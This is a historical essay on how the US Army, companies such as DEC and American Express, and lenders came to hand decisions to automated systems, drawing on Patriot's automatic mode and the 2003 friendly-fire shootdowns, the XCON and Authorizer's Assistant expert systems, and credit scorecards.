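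### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves Patriot from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with the same radar, computer and missiles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, call this trading control to the computer.

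John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard.

The United States built Safeguard to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space and deployed it only briefly in the 1970s. Once people gave permission to start, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because the system had to respond to the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when an army will accept almost any risk of error, and because few harmless objects fly at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters and helicopters, where its program is much more likely to misidentify something.

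This made Patriot brittle. Its program sorts objects by features such as speed, height and direction of flight, and it has to put each one in some category. A missile diving at a radar and an aircraft descending to land nearby may have similar features. A person who knows there is an air base behind the radar has a reason to hesitate, but the program cannot take the base into account unless a designer anticipated the case. Hawley describes the program as working in black and white and leaving the grey cases to the operators, who can deal with them only if they have the time and expertise.

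Automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence the program's choices, short of stopping a shot. Some people in the Army still wanted to make it the normal way of using Patriot. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view, and when the Army began fielding the system in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It kept the mode because the logic already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency.

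### What the Army learned from the Scuds

The Army gave up its caution in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Engineers had been upgrading Patriot since 1988 to hit such short-range missiles. Intercepting one takes too many calculations in too little time for a person to approve each step, so crews switched the system to automatic and monitored it.

How well Patriot performed against the Scuds is still disputed, but it failed badly at least once, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Patriot could no longer track the missile accurately because a timing error in its software had grown during long continuous operation. Ding writes that specialists already knew of the fault and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting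 it.

The Army nevertheless came home "very full of itself", in Hawley's words. There were stories of Patriot nearly firing at friendly aircraft in automatic mode, but it had not hit any. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using the mode this way. His warning had no effect. Twelve years later, a technical specialist who had investigated the accidents of 2003 told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

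In the meantime the Army staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and cut their training, although Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that reliable automation calls for *more* spending on training. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the fault, and the warning did not reach the operators' trainers. The operators practised set drills until they could perform them smoothly. Hawley thinks this left the crews, like the program, likely to fail in unusual situations, because both had been prepared for the same standard ones.

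### The Tornado

A Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado early in the invasion of Iraq. It was returning to its base in Kuwait in the small hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what went wrong:

1. Ground staff tested the Tornado's identification equipment before the flight, and it worked. Later it stopped answering, probably because of a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit.
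2. Near home the pilot began a normal descent, following the published procedure for speed and height.
3. The descent matched the Patriot program's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The description was very broad because it covered missiles of this type from all over the world, whether or not Iraq had them.
4. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
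5. The Patriot's equipment asked the aircraft to identify itself by an encrypted signal and got no answer. There was also a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
6. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died.

The battery was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had waited, the program would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew's training had stressed firing early, and it had covered generic threats, with little about Iraq's actual weapons or false alarms.

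It isn't entirely clear who or what made the final decision. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley treats the accident as a result of automatic mode. He also says the crew had less than ten seconds to act, not a minute. Whichever account is right, the crew acted as the Army had trained them to. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US defence department article, reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

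### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. They told the batteries to put their launchers on standby, because returning to semi-automatic mode would have made it much harder to stop ballistic missiles. The program could stay in automatic mode and keep tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

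On 2 April two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but there was no missile. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars near one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could interfere and create a false missile track. CBS-11, a local American television station, claimed that Patriot units had seen hundreds of these false tracks during the war. That figure needs some caution, because the station wrongly said that the Tornado had also appeared as a ballistic missile.

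A second report of the same missile must have made the warning more convincing, but it was not independent evidence if interference between the radars caused the track. In 1979 and 1980 NORAD's officers could check a false warning against satellites and radars that the fault had not affected. The Patriot staff had no comparable way to find out in time whether the missile was real.

The officer in charge at the battalion, known as the tactical director, then ordered: "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to fire. But Patriot would fire by itself as soon as three things were true:

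- the battery was in automatic mode;
- the program had classified a track as a ballistic missile;
- a launcher was ready.

The first two conditions were already met. The order met the remaining one, and the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker instead found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

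The standby order shows how hard it is to add human control to a system whose designers did not plan for it. The order turned a routine preparation into the firing decision, although commanders thought it had restored human control. The officer who ordered that preparation kept formal authority over the launchers but lost effective control of them, because he did not know that his order was a decision to fire.

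The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. He accused the board of judging in hindsight and doubted that the launch crew knew they were shooting at an F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the public waited more than 20 months for the investigation's findings.

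### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did its main job well in 2003. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight of the engagements as certain successes and one as probable. US Central Command told Arms Control Today that Patriot units did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

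American Patriot units therefore fired at eleven targets. Nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft, and three aircrew were killed. Friendly aircraft were the targets in 18% of engagements, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable. The Board counts a third incident, in which a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) says the jet fired on the battery's radar unit. Nobody was killed. Ding includes this incident and counts three friendly-fire cases out of twelve, although the Patriot battery was the target and did not fire.

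Patriot's error rate was much lower when measured against all friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a war with only 400 friendly sorties would have had about a one in fifty chance of a mistaken shootdown, and the Army might well have concluded that automatic mode was safe. Nearly a fifth of Patriot's engagements were mistakes mainly because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Board similarly noted that with 60 batteries in the field, even very unlikely failures could lead to an accident.

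The Board's panel, whose members included Robert Everett of SAGE, found that the encrypted identification system had worked very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had insisted on fixing it properly. It also criticised a "largely automatic" way of operating, with crews who had learned to trust the software. That approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but not conditions in which many friendly aircraft were flying.

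### Taking authority back

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, began requiring units to get permission for each shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. It did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

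The Defense Science Board recommended a more lasting change, a move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach in which Patriot's operators understand and control each step. It also recommended that crews train on confusing situations without being told about them beforehand. The Army changed the software, the training and the chain of command. It also tested a new fire coordination centre at battalion level, after concluding that two people in a van should no longer make these decisions alone.

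These reforms helped less than the Army had hoped. In a 2006 test of the new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events didn't follow the test script, and that training was not much longer than before. The Air Force still held the authority to fire at that time. This restriction applied to American units. Other countries that own Patriot, including Ukraine since 2023, set their own rules.

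The Navy has not solved the problem either. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter that had been misidentified as an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of missiles in the preceding months. The ship's captain lost his post in January 2025.

Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. American rules have long required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) propose in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that it should mean consciously deciding whether to shoot, which would rule out accepting the computer's recommendation without thought. In Hawley's experience, officials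 were often satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the console.

Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference. The crews had little time, and the identification system gave them little information to justify overruling the program. He would involve operators much earlier, while engineers can still change the design. Hawley largely agrees that the design process was at fault, and he is no longer sure that any amount of training can prepare people to supervise such a system reliably.

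The Tornado case partly supports each of them. No training could have repaired the aircraft's identification equipment or delivered the missing radios. But a crew who knew which missiles Iraq had, and who had practised with false alarms, might have used their minute differently. In the F/A-18 case, the most useful training would have been a simple lesson for the tactical director on what would happen if he made a launcher ready while a battery was in automatic mode.

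### Why the Army let the computer fire

Patriot already had an automatic mode when the Army told crews not to use it. By 1991 the upgraded system could hit a ballistic missile. Without that ability there would have been no job to hand over, which fits the weakest version of the claim that greater machine intelligence leads armies to hand over decisions. But the problem behind the original ban remained. Patriot still confused aircraft with missiles, and it still relied on firing logic from a system of the early 1970s. The target had changed, and human delay is so dangerous when a missile is incoming that an army will accept a program it would never trust with ordinary aircraft.

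Speed explains why crews used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but not why the Army shortened their training or taught them that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army made those choices because it trusted Patriot. That trust had grown because the system seemed to have worked in 1991 and had not yet shot down a friendly aircraft. Laboratory experiments have found that people come to rely too much on a machine in much the same way. In the Army, that trust spread through the whole organisation, including the people who decided how much training a crew needed.

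Hawley writes that the Army "edged into" this position "by degrees" over 25 years. This account is some of the better evidence that an army can gradually hand authority to machines without planning to. It only weakly supports the idea that greater machine intelligence causes this, because the Army gave Patriot more authority than its ability to recognise aircraft justified.

The Air Force reversed the arrangement within days, so the drift could be undone. But by then Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire at Patriot's positions, and the restriction had no visible drawback. The restriction might not have lasted a week under heavy attack. After decades of warning about automatic mode, Hawley still thinks that people approving each shot could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

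## Expert systems in companies, 1980 to 1995

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, was using an expert system in its factories by January 1980, three years before DARPA launched Strategic Computing. Other companies later built hundreds more. A wrong answer usually risked money rather than lives, so companies could try a program on a job and drop it if they didn't like the results. They dropped many, often for reasons mostly unrelated to how well the programs worked.

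### How rules lead to a conclusion

A typical expert system had a list of if-then rules, a working memory that held the facts of the current case, and an interpreter that applied the rules to those facts. The interpreter found the rules whose conditions all held, chose one and carried it out. That changed the facts, so the interpreter repeated the process until no rule applied.

Suppose a customer orders a computer and a disk drive but forgets the controller, the circuit board that connects them. An invented program for checking such orders has three rules:

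1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and the cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller is in a slot and no cable connects it to its drive, add a cable long enough to reach.

At first only rule 1 applies. It adds a controller that has no slot yet, so rule 2 applies and assigns it one. Rule 3 then adds the cable. If the customer asks why the bill includes a cable, an engineer can trace the reason back through the three rules.

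Suppose the manufacturer brings out a drive with a controller built in. Rule 1 adds a second controller, because the person who wrote it had never seen such a drive. An engineer can add a fourth rule: if the order includes a disk drive but no controller, and the drive has one built in, mark the controller as supplied. Rules 1 and 4 now both apply to such an order, and DEC's program settled such conflicts by choosing the more specific rule. The program has not learned anything by itself, since somebody had to notice the mistake, work out the exception and write it down.

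### XCON and the technical editors

DEC's program, first called R1 and later XCON, configured orders for the company's VAX computers. DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and customers sometimes forgot essential ones or chose incompatible ones. Employees called technical editors found these problems and drew up instructions for assembling the machine. According to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, this work had become a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate it had failed.

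DEC had therefore wanted to hand the job to a machine for some time, but could not until somebody wrote a better program. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it, using a programming language that came out of DARPA-sponsored research. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes how he showed experts the program's answers, asked what was wrong with them and turned their corrections into rules. Handling special situations took twice as many rules as doing the basic job.

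In late 1979 DEC tested the program on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human editors did not normally work out. The experts thought the program would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses.

The technical editor for the VAX then became the program's "supervisor". He examined each diagram and passed the correct ones to the technicians who built the machines, so a person still made the final decision. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although DEC had expected the program to get at least 90% right by then. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: errors in the parts database, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the data people typed in, and cases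 where the program was right and the person was confused. If each report concerned a different order, the program's rules or database were at fault in about 24% of orders, and people wrongly blamed the program in about 8%.

About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and McDermott had designed the program to add whatever was missing. The program could do this well, but the choice belonged to the customer who was paying, and the factory objected. When an order lacked a part, factory staff built what they could and asked the customer whether to add the part or ship the leftover components as spares. McDermott had to change the program so that it also produced a configuration without the additions.

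The program improved, and it grew as DEC gave it more to do:

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration version for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Rules for special situations |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version with less repetition |
| December 1980 | 850 | Corrections and new abilities, such as planning the floor layout |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States |
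| 1986 | 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 computers as well |
| About 1987 | 6,200 | Further products and revisions |

In *Expert Systems*, a review of how such projects had gone, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report that XCON configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders by 1986. They report that XCON made the technical editors more productive and more satisfied because it left them the interesting problems. They don't report how closely the editors still checked the routine orders, which would show how much control the editors kept in practice.

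Some of the editors' influence moved to the group that maintained XCON. When a factory reported a problem, an engineer in that group determined whether the configuration was wrong, and a programmer then changed the rule for every factory. An editor who had once solved the problem his own way now had to persuade the group. Bobrow and colleagues mention, as an unexpected benefit, that XCON's configurations were much more consistent than the editors', so DEC could tune its factory to suit them. Such consistency leaves less room for an individual editor's judgement, even if he still signs the diagram.

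### What XCON cost to maintain

DEC planned for a group of 12 people to maintain XCON in the first year. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system, because a program soon becomes obsolete if nobody updates it. By 1986 DEC had put more than 50 person-years into XCON.

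The work of maintaining XCON did not taper off. When it had 6,200 rules, about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. Each change could interact with rules somebody else had written years earlier. DEC eventually developed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it, mainly so that its staff could keep changing the rules.

Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts the savings at $25 million a year and says XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. A University of Auckland course text says DEC claimed about $40 million. Neither source shows how its figure was calculated. If the 80,000 orders were spread evenly over the years, $25 million a year would be around $2,000 per order, which is not absurd for computers that often cost more than $100,000 each. Fifty person-years would have cost about $10 million even at a generous $200,000 each,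 so XCON probably paid for itself even if DEC overstated the savings severalfold.

Even so, Bobrow and colleagues write that DEC almost cancelled the program three times, because people had expected an instant expert. McDermott expected DEC's caution to disappear after each success, but for two years it hardly did. He attributed the program's survival partly to luck. At each stage a few people in a position to help were convinced by it, and people were rarely disappointed enough to turn against it.

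### American Express's Authorizer's Assistant

XCON's mistakes could delay a delivery. American Express used an expert system for a more delicate decision, whether to refuse a card purchase while the customer waited in the shop.

American Express's main computer system already approved most charges without human review. It referred doubtful ones to human authorizers, for example when the cardholder had not yet paid off any charges, or when unusually large or frequent purchases suggested fraud. In 1988 the company introduced the Authorizer's Assistant to help with these referrals. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the program as an adviser. It looked up the cardholder's history, suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone, and recommended whether to accept the charge. Another screen showed the reasons for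 the recommendation and the company policy behind each one.

By 1992 the program had a larger role. According to American Express's own account, *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), it resolved some of the referred charges itself and sent only the rest to an authorizer, with advice. Authorizers no longer had any discretion over the charges it resolved. They could still disagree with its advice on the rest, but with a recommendation and a policy statement in front of them. None of these accounts gives the number of recommendations that authorizers rejected.

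The program did do well in tests. Kingston reports that it handled 96.5% of charges correctly, while human authorizers averaged 85%. At those rates, the program would make fewer than a quarter as many errors. But his sources included Inference, the company that supplied the software, and he does not explain how the testers decided which answers were right. If they relied on the experts who had supplied the rules, the comparison favoured the program.

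In an example Kingston gives, a cardholder explains to the authorizer that it is winter and his wife has just had a premature baby. The program could not take this into account, and it could not draw conclusions from the name of the shop either. These limits were a sensible reason to keep a person on the telephone for difficult cases.

A sister program, the Credit Assistant, shows more clearly why American Express handed decisions to machines. It helped analysts review accounts that the company's statistical risk models had flagged, and its recommendations went as far as cancelling a card. When there were unexpectedly many cases, managers could use a control panel to authorise the program to resolve certain kinds without an analyst. The program was no better at the job on busy days, but delay did more harm, as it did for a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, so the managers accepted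 the program's judgement. Unlike the Army, they had planned for this and could switch the extra authority off again in the evening.

The company also wanted its staff to treat customers consistently and to obey each state's debt collection laws. The program was therefore partly meant to reduce their discretion, for example by keeping an analyst in Maine from forgetting that a collection method allowed in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

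*AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's column from the early 1990s, reported that the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorizers and saved tens of millions of dollars. The company did not necessarily dismiss 700 people, because the number of charges may also have grown. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, an American Express director told Hernandez (2001) that the original rules were still in use after 13 years and that the whole system had about 35,000 rules. lemonodor's *Authorization Assistance* (2003) quotes a 2003 message from a developer who wrote that his team had been told to reassess the entire system.

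### What happened to the others

XCON and the Authorizer's Assistant became famous because they succeeded. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii, 1988) collected such stories from American Express, IBM, Toyota and others, but a collection of successes can't show how many other projects failed. A 1988 Los Angeles Times review, also titled *The Rise of the Expert Company*, said the book left little doubt that AI was changing how major companies worked. The book's figures are best read as claims by advocates. Its subtitle included the words "Huge Profits", and Edward Feigenbaum, the computer scientist who had warned Congress about Japan, also supported a company that sold the technology, according to a former analyst's recollections in Software Memories' *AI memories*.

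American Express had an earlier failure with K:Base, an expert system it began in 1984 and meant to use to get the best exchange rates when moving money between countries. The project was too broad, and the company abandoned it amid internal politics and complaints that the vendor had promised too much. The company's technology fund expected about half of its projects to fail.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first wave more systematically. He started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems that companies had built in the early and mid-1980s. He selected an important subset, tracked the systems down by telephone and collected detailed information about each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

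The obvious explanation would be that the programs didn't work or cost too much. Gill's statistical and qualitative analysis pointed elsewhere. The short life of many systems did not come from missing their technical or economic targets. The most important causes seemed to be:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep the people who had developed it;
- the move from developing the system to maintaining it went badly;
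- the company's priorities changed.

This is strong evidence that good performance alone does not ensure that a machine keeps making a decision. A program could do what its owners had asked, at a cost they had accepted, and still be out of use five years later because its programmer had found another job. The survival of one-third of the programs also fits McDermott's account, in which having sponsors and no opponents mattered nearly as much as the program's rules.

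Gill's findings call for some caution. People who had built a system may have preferred to blame management when Gill telephoned. Many of these programs only gave advice, so a company that dropped one had no authority to take back. "Disuse" also covers cases where the company stopped making the product or bought different software, as well as cases where people took the decision back.

Maintenance is as much a technical problem as a managerial one. A program with hand-written rules gets worse whenever products or policies change and nobody updates the rules. A system that met its targets in 1987 may have been giving poor advice by 1991 if its developer had left. DEC could afford a dozen people to prevent this, but a smaller company with one programmer could not. User resistance and changed priorities are clearer counterexamples, because neither depends on the program getting worse.

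People in the business generally agreed with Gill that management was important. Goldsmith (1990) wrote in *Beyond technology* that American Express saw success with new technology as mainly a management issue. *Evolutionary Steps in Expert Systems Projects*, a study of two companies, found that support from top managers was critical in both.

### How widely companies used them

Surveys from the 1990s give very different impressions of expert systems. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use and called them indispensable to managers. Some had cut tasks from days to minutes. But the survey counted publications, and companies are much more likely to write about launching a system than about switching it off. Gill's results suggest that many of the 440 did not last.

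For *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (1997), Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney asked British organisations about expert systems and found that they made very little use of them. Where organisations did use them, it was often for routine work. In an earlier British survey, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins had expected a sharp rise in working systems within a year, but listed weak commitment from managers, poor organisation and fear of the cost as obstacles.

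D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also mention business secrecy, which may have made use look lower than it was. The head of the firm that had supplied the Authorizer's Assistant told Hernandez that customers refused to let him publicise their systems because they did not want competitors to copy them. He had a motive to say this, since he was selling the technology, but the explanation is plausible for a few valuable systems. Secrecy is less likely to have hidden widespread use from a survey that went to the organisations themselves.

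If competition forces companies to delegate, those that neglected a useful program should have suffered for it. Coakes and colleagues interviewed 12 senior managers who thought that British firms might lose their advantage this way. But that was a prediction, and the sums involved were often too small to make much difference. American Express estimated that the Credit Assistant saved it at least $1.4 million a year, a small amount for a company with revenues in the billions.

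### Were they intelligent enough to count?

A defender of the claim can reply that this evidence doesn't count against it, because these programs were too narrow to be intelligent. XCON could configure DEC's computers and nothing else. Bobrow and colleagues agree that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus, and they describe most of them as shallow. For example, a medical program might connect symptoms with diseases without any model of how a disease causes a symptom.

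The reply is somewhat persuasive, since intelligence depends partly on the range of problems a system can handle. It also explains some of the limits that companies set. Engineers at Xerox built an expert system called Pride to help design the paper-handling parts of copiers. They made it a designer's assistant rather than an automatic designer because they knew it would always lack some of the necessary knowledge. American Express left telephone calls to a human authorizer for a similar reason.

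But narrowness does not explain which systems companies kept. The Authorizer's Assistant was as narrow as any of them, yet it made decisions on its own for well over a decade. It handled thousands of cases of the same kind, and slow answers annoyed customers. If companies had abandoned the other systems because they were narrow, Gill should have found that those systems failed at their tasks, and in general he did not. Anyone who defends the claim that intelligence leads to delegation by ruling out expert systems as unintelligent also cannot use the Authorizer's Assistant as evidence for it.

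The better version of the reply is that a machine with broader abilities could have read DEC's new parts list and updated itself, without depending on one programmer staying with the company. That would have removed two of Gill's four main causes, but it would have done less about employees who did not want the system and nothing about a new manager with other priorities.

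## Lending, fraud detection and share trading before 2005

American lenders were using cardboard scorecards to make loan decisions two decades before DEC tested XCON. Each scorecard was a table of points that a clerk added up to see whether an applicant was likely to repay. Scorecards had none of the reasoning that made expert systems famous, but they outlasted nearly all expert systems. By 2007 Fair Isaac, the company that first sold scorecards, estimated that its scores played a part in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year.

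### From answers to points

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac and Company in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty large lenders to explain their idea and got one reply, from a finance company called American Investment (Poon, 2007, *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*). They installed the first commercial scorecards there in 1958. Clerks in small-town offices had to use the cards without calculators, so the cards required only addition.

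Poon (2012), in *What Lenders See*, reproduces a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac printed in a customer newsletter in 1977. An invented applicant would score as follows:

| Question | Applicant's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Years in present job | 6 | 38 |
| Loans from finance companies | None | 22 |
| Department store accounts | One | 15 |
| Years at present address | 4 | 38 |
| Bank account | Checking only | 28 |
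| Income, presumably monthly | $900 | 47 |
| Worst credit bureau rating | One bad mark | −13 |
| Credit inquiries in the last six months | Two | −2 |
| **Total** | | **173** |

The newsletter's scorecard gives no cut-off. If the lender had set one at 180, the clerk would have refused the loan. An income of $1,200 would have earned the applicant 12 more points, enough to get the loan despite the bad mark. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), loan officers often used a series of separate requirements instead, and might reject an applicant at the first one he failed without looking at the rest.

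The points come from past loans. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual for bank examiners, says that a typical sample has at least 1,000 borrowers who repaid, 1,000 who did not and about 750 applicants whom the lender refused. A statistical procedure then finds the points that best separate the good borrowers from the bad. This can produce rules that a loan officer probably would not have invented: on the 1977 card, somebody less than a year into a job got 35 points, five more than somebody who had been there for two years.

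A score becomes a decision once the lender knows what the odds are at each score and what a mistake costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lender earns $100 on a good loan and loses $1,500 on a bad one. It then needs at least 15 good borrowers for every bad one. If people who score 180 repay at exactly those odds, and the odds double with every 20 points, the odds at a score of *s* are

15 × 2^((*s* − 180)/20).

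At 173, the odds of repayment are about 11.8 to 1. Lending to such people would bring in $1,180 for every $1,500 lost, so the lender should refuse them.

A scorecard is therefore a simple learning system, but it can learn only from the applicants the lender approved. Refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the records show which approvals were mistakes but not which refusals were. Calculation cannot supply the missing information, so scorecard builders guess how the refused applicants would have behaved.

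### What a loan officer cost

Small loans were barely worth making in the 1940s and 1950s because each one took so much office work. Poon's dissertation quotes lenders at trade conferences of the period. One finance company spent $8.14 in 1947 to make, service and collect every $100 of credit, while National City Bank of New York lost only 30 cents per $100 to bad debts in 1953.

These were different lenders, but the gap is so wide that halving the office work would have saved far more than predicting every default perfectly. Some of the office work was chasing late payers, so better predictions would have reduced it a little too. A custom scorecard cost about $32,000 to develop, or 32 cents per application if used for 100,000 applications. The Federal Reserve notes that scoring a few million cases costs a lender little more than scoring a few hundred.

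By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers were using credit scoring. At first a person still collected the answers, added up the points and could treat the total as advice. Computers later took over all these steps. American Banker's *Building Business on Quick Lending Decisions*, a trade-press account, reports that loan officers in the mid-1980s still pulled credit reports by hand and took hours or days to decide, and that many felt "victimized" when computerised scoring arrived. Eventually scoring systems made complete decisions using criteria set only by risk managers, though senior lenders still decided close cases. The people quoted were selling such systems, so their claim that loan officers quickly accepted them is less reliable than their description of how the process changed.

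The FDIC manual describes the same division of labour at some banks, which set a band of scores around the cut-off and send only applicants within it to a person. If the band in the earlier example ran from 170 to 190, a person would review the applicant with 173 points, and the computer would refuse one with 140.

Formal authority moved from local officers to the managers who chose the cut-off. Those managers could now raise or lower the approval rate in hundreds of offices by changing one number, whereas telling officers to be a bit more careful had never changed it reliably. Leavitt and Whisler had predicted this centralisation in 1958.

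Many of the automated decisions were also new. In the 1980s Fair Isaac began building scorecards from credit bureau files alone, and lenders used them to choose which people to mail card offers to when those people had never applied, a choice no loan officer had been making before. The Federal Reserve thinks that mass lending of small sums, at 2007 rates, would probably have been impossible without scoring. Counting every automatic approval as a decision taken from a person would therefore exaggerate how many decisions passed from people to machines.

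People still decided whether to make large loans to companies, because these loans were few, each was different, and the loan officer's salary was tiny compared with the sum at stake.

### The law on the side of the machine

Loan officers also had prejudices. According to The Independent's *Lenders know the score*, old-school American credit managers would not lend to "the three Bs" (beauticians, bartenders and barbers). In Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), the historian Josh Lauer describes managers who tried to judge whether an applicant seemed mature and organised, and who could reject people because of their race or sex.

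The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress widened in 1976, made it illegal to refuse credit on such grounds. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act let lenders consider age in a scoring system only if the system was empirically based and statistically sound. A lender accused of discrimination could show a court that it used the same table of points for every applicant, but it had no way to show how 800 branch managers had reasoned.

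A point system can be consistent and still be unfair. Capon (1978), in *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants*, argued that such systems could also discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. A scorecard that gives points for living in certain neighbourhoods may consistently exclude most members of a minority, even if race is not one of its criteria.

Still, the law gave banks a reason to restrict human discretion. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, said that scoring could improve compliance with the Act and listed "excessive overrides" among its improper uses. An override is a decision to lend to somebody who scores below the cut-off or to refuse somebody who scores above it. An OCC press release (1997) warned that too many overrides could undermine a model's integrity. American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About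 Applying Credit Scoring Models* quotes the underlying concern that lenders who override often may not treat all applicants alike.

Bankers passed on a rumour that examiners would look for discrimination at any lender that overrode more than 10% of its scores. BankersOnline, an advice site, confirmed that this was "the word on the street" but said the written procedures contained no such limit. Loan officers could still override a score, but an examiner could ask about each override.

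The delegation model assigns the machine a penalty, *a*, for leaving nobody answerable. In American lending, part of that penalty fell on the loan officer instead, because a court might punish the officer's unexplained judgement.

### Does overruling the score help?

In *Machine + Man* (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta tested whether lenders do better when they can change a program's assessments. They worked with a company whose program assessed business customers for firms that sell on credit. Randomly chosen lenders got a slider that let them adjust the assessment within limits, while the rest had to accept it unchanged. Lenders with the slider got better results, which suggests that they had information about their customers that the program lacked.

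By contrast, Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams report in *Rise of the Machines* on another randomised experiment, at an American car lender, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and about 7% fewer of them defaulted. The algorithm and people did equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did worse on the risky and complicated ones, which lenders usually reserve for them.

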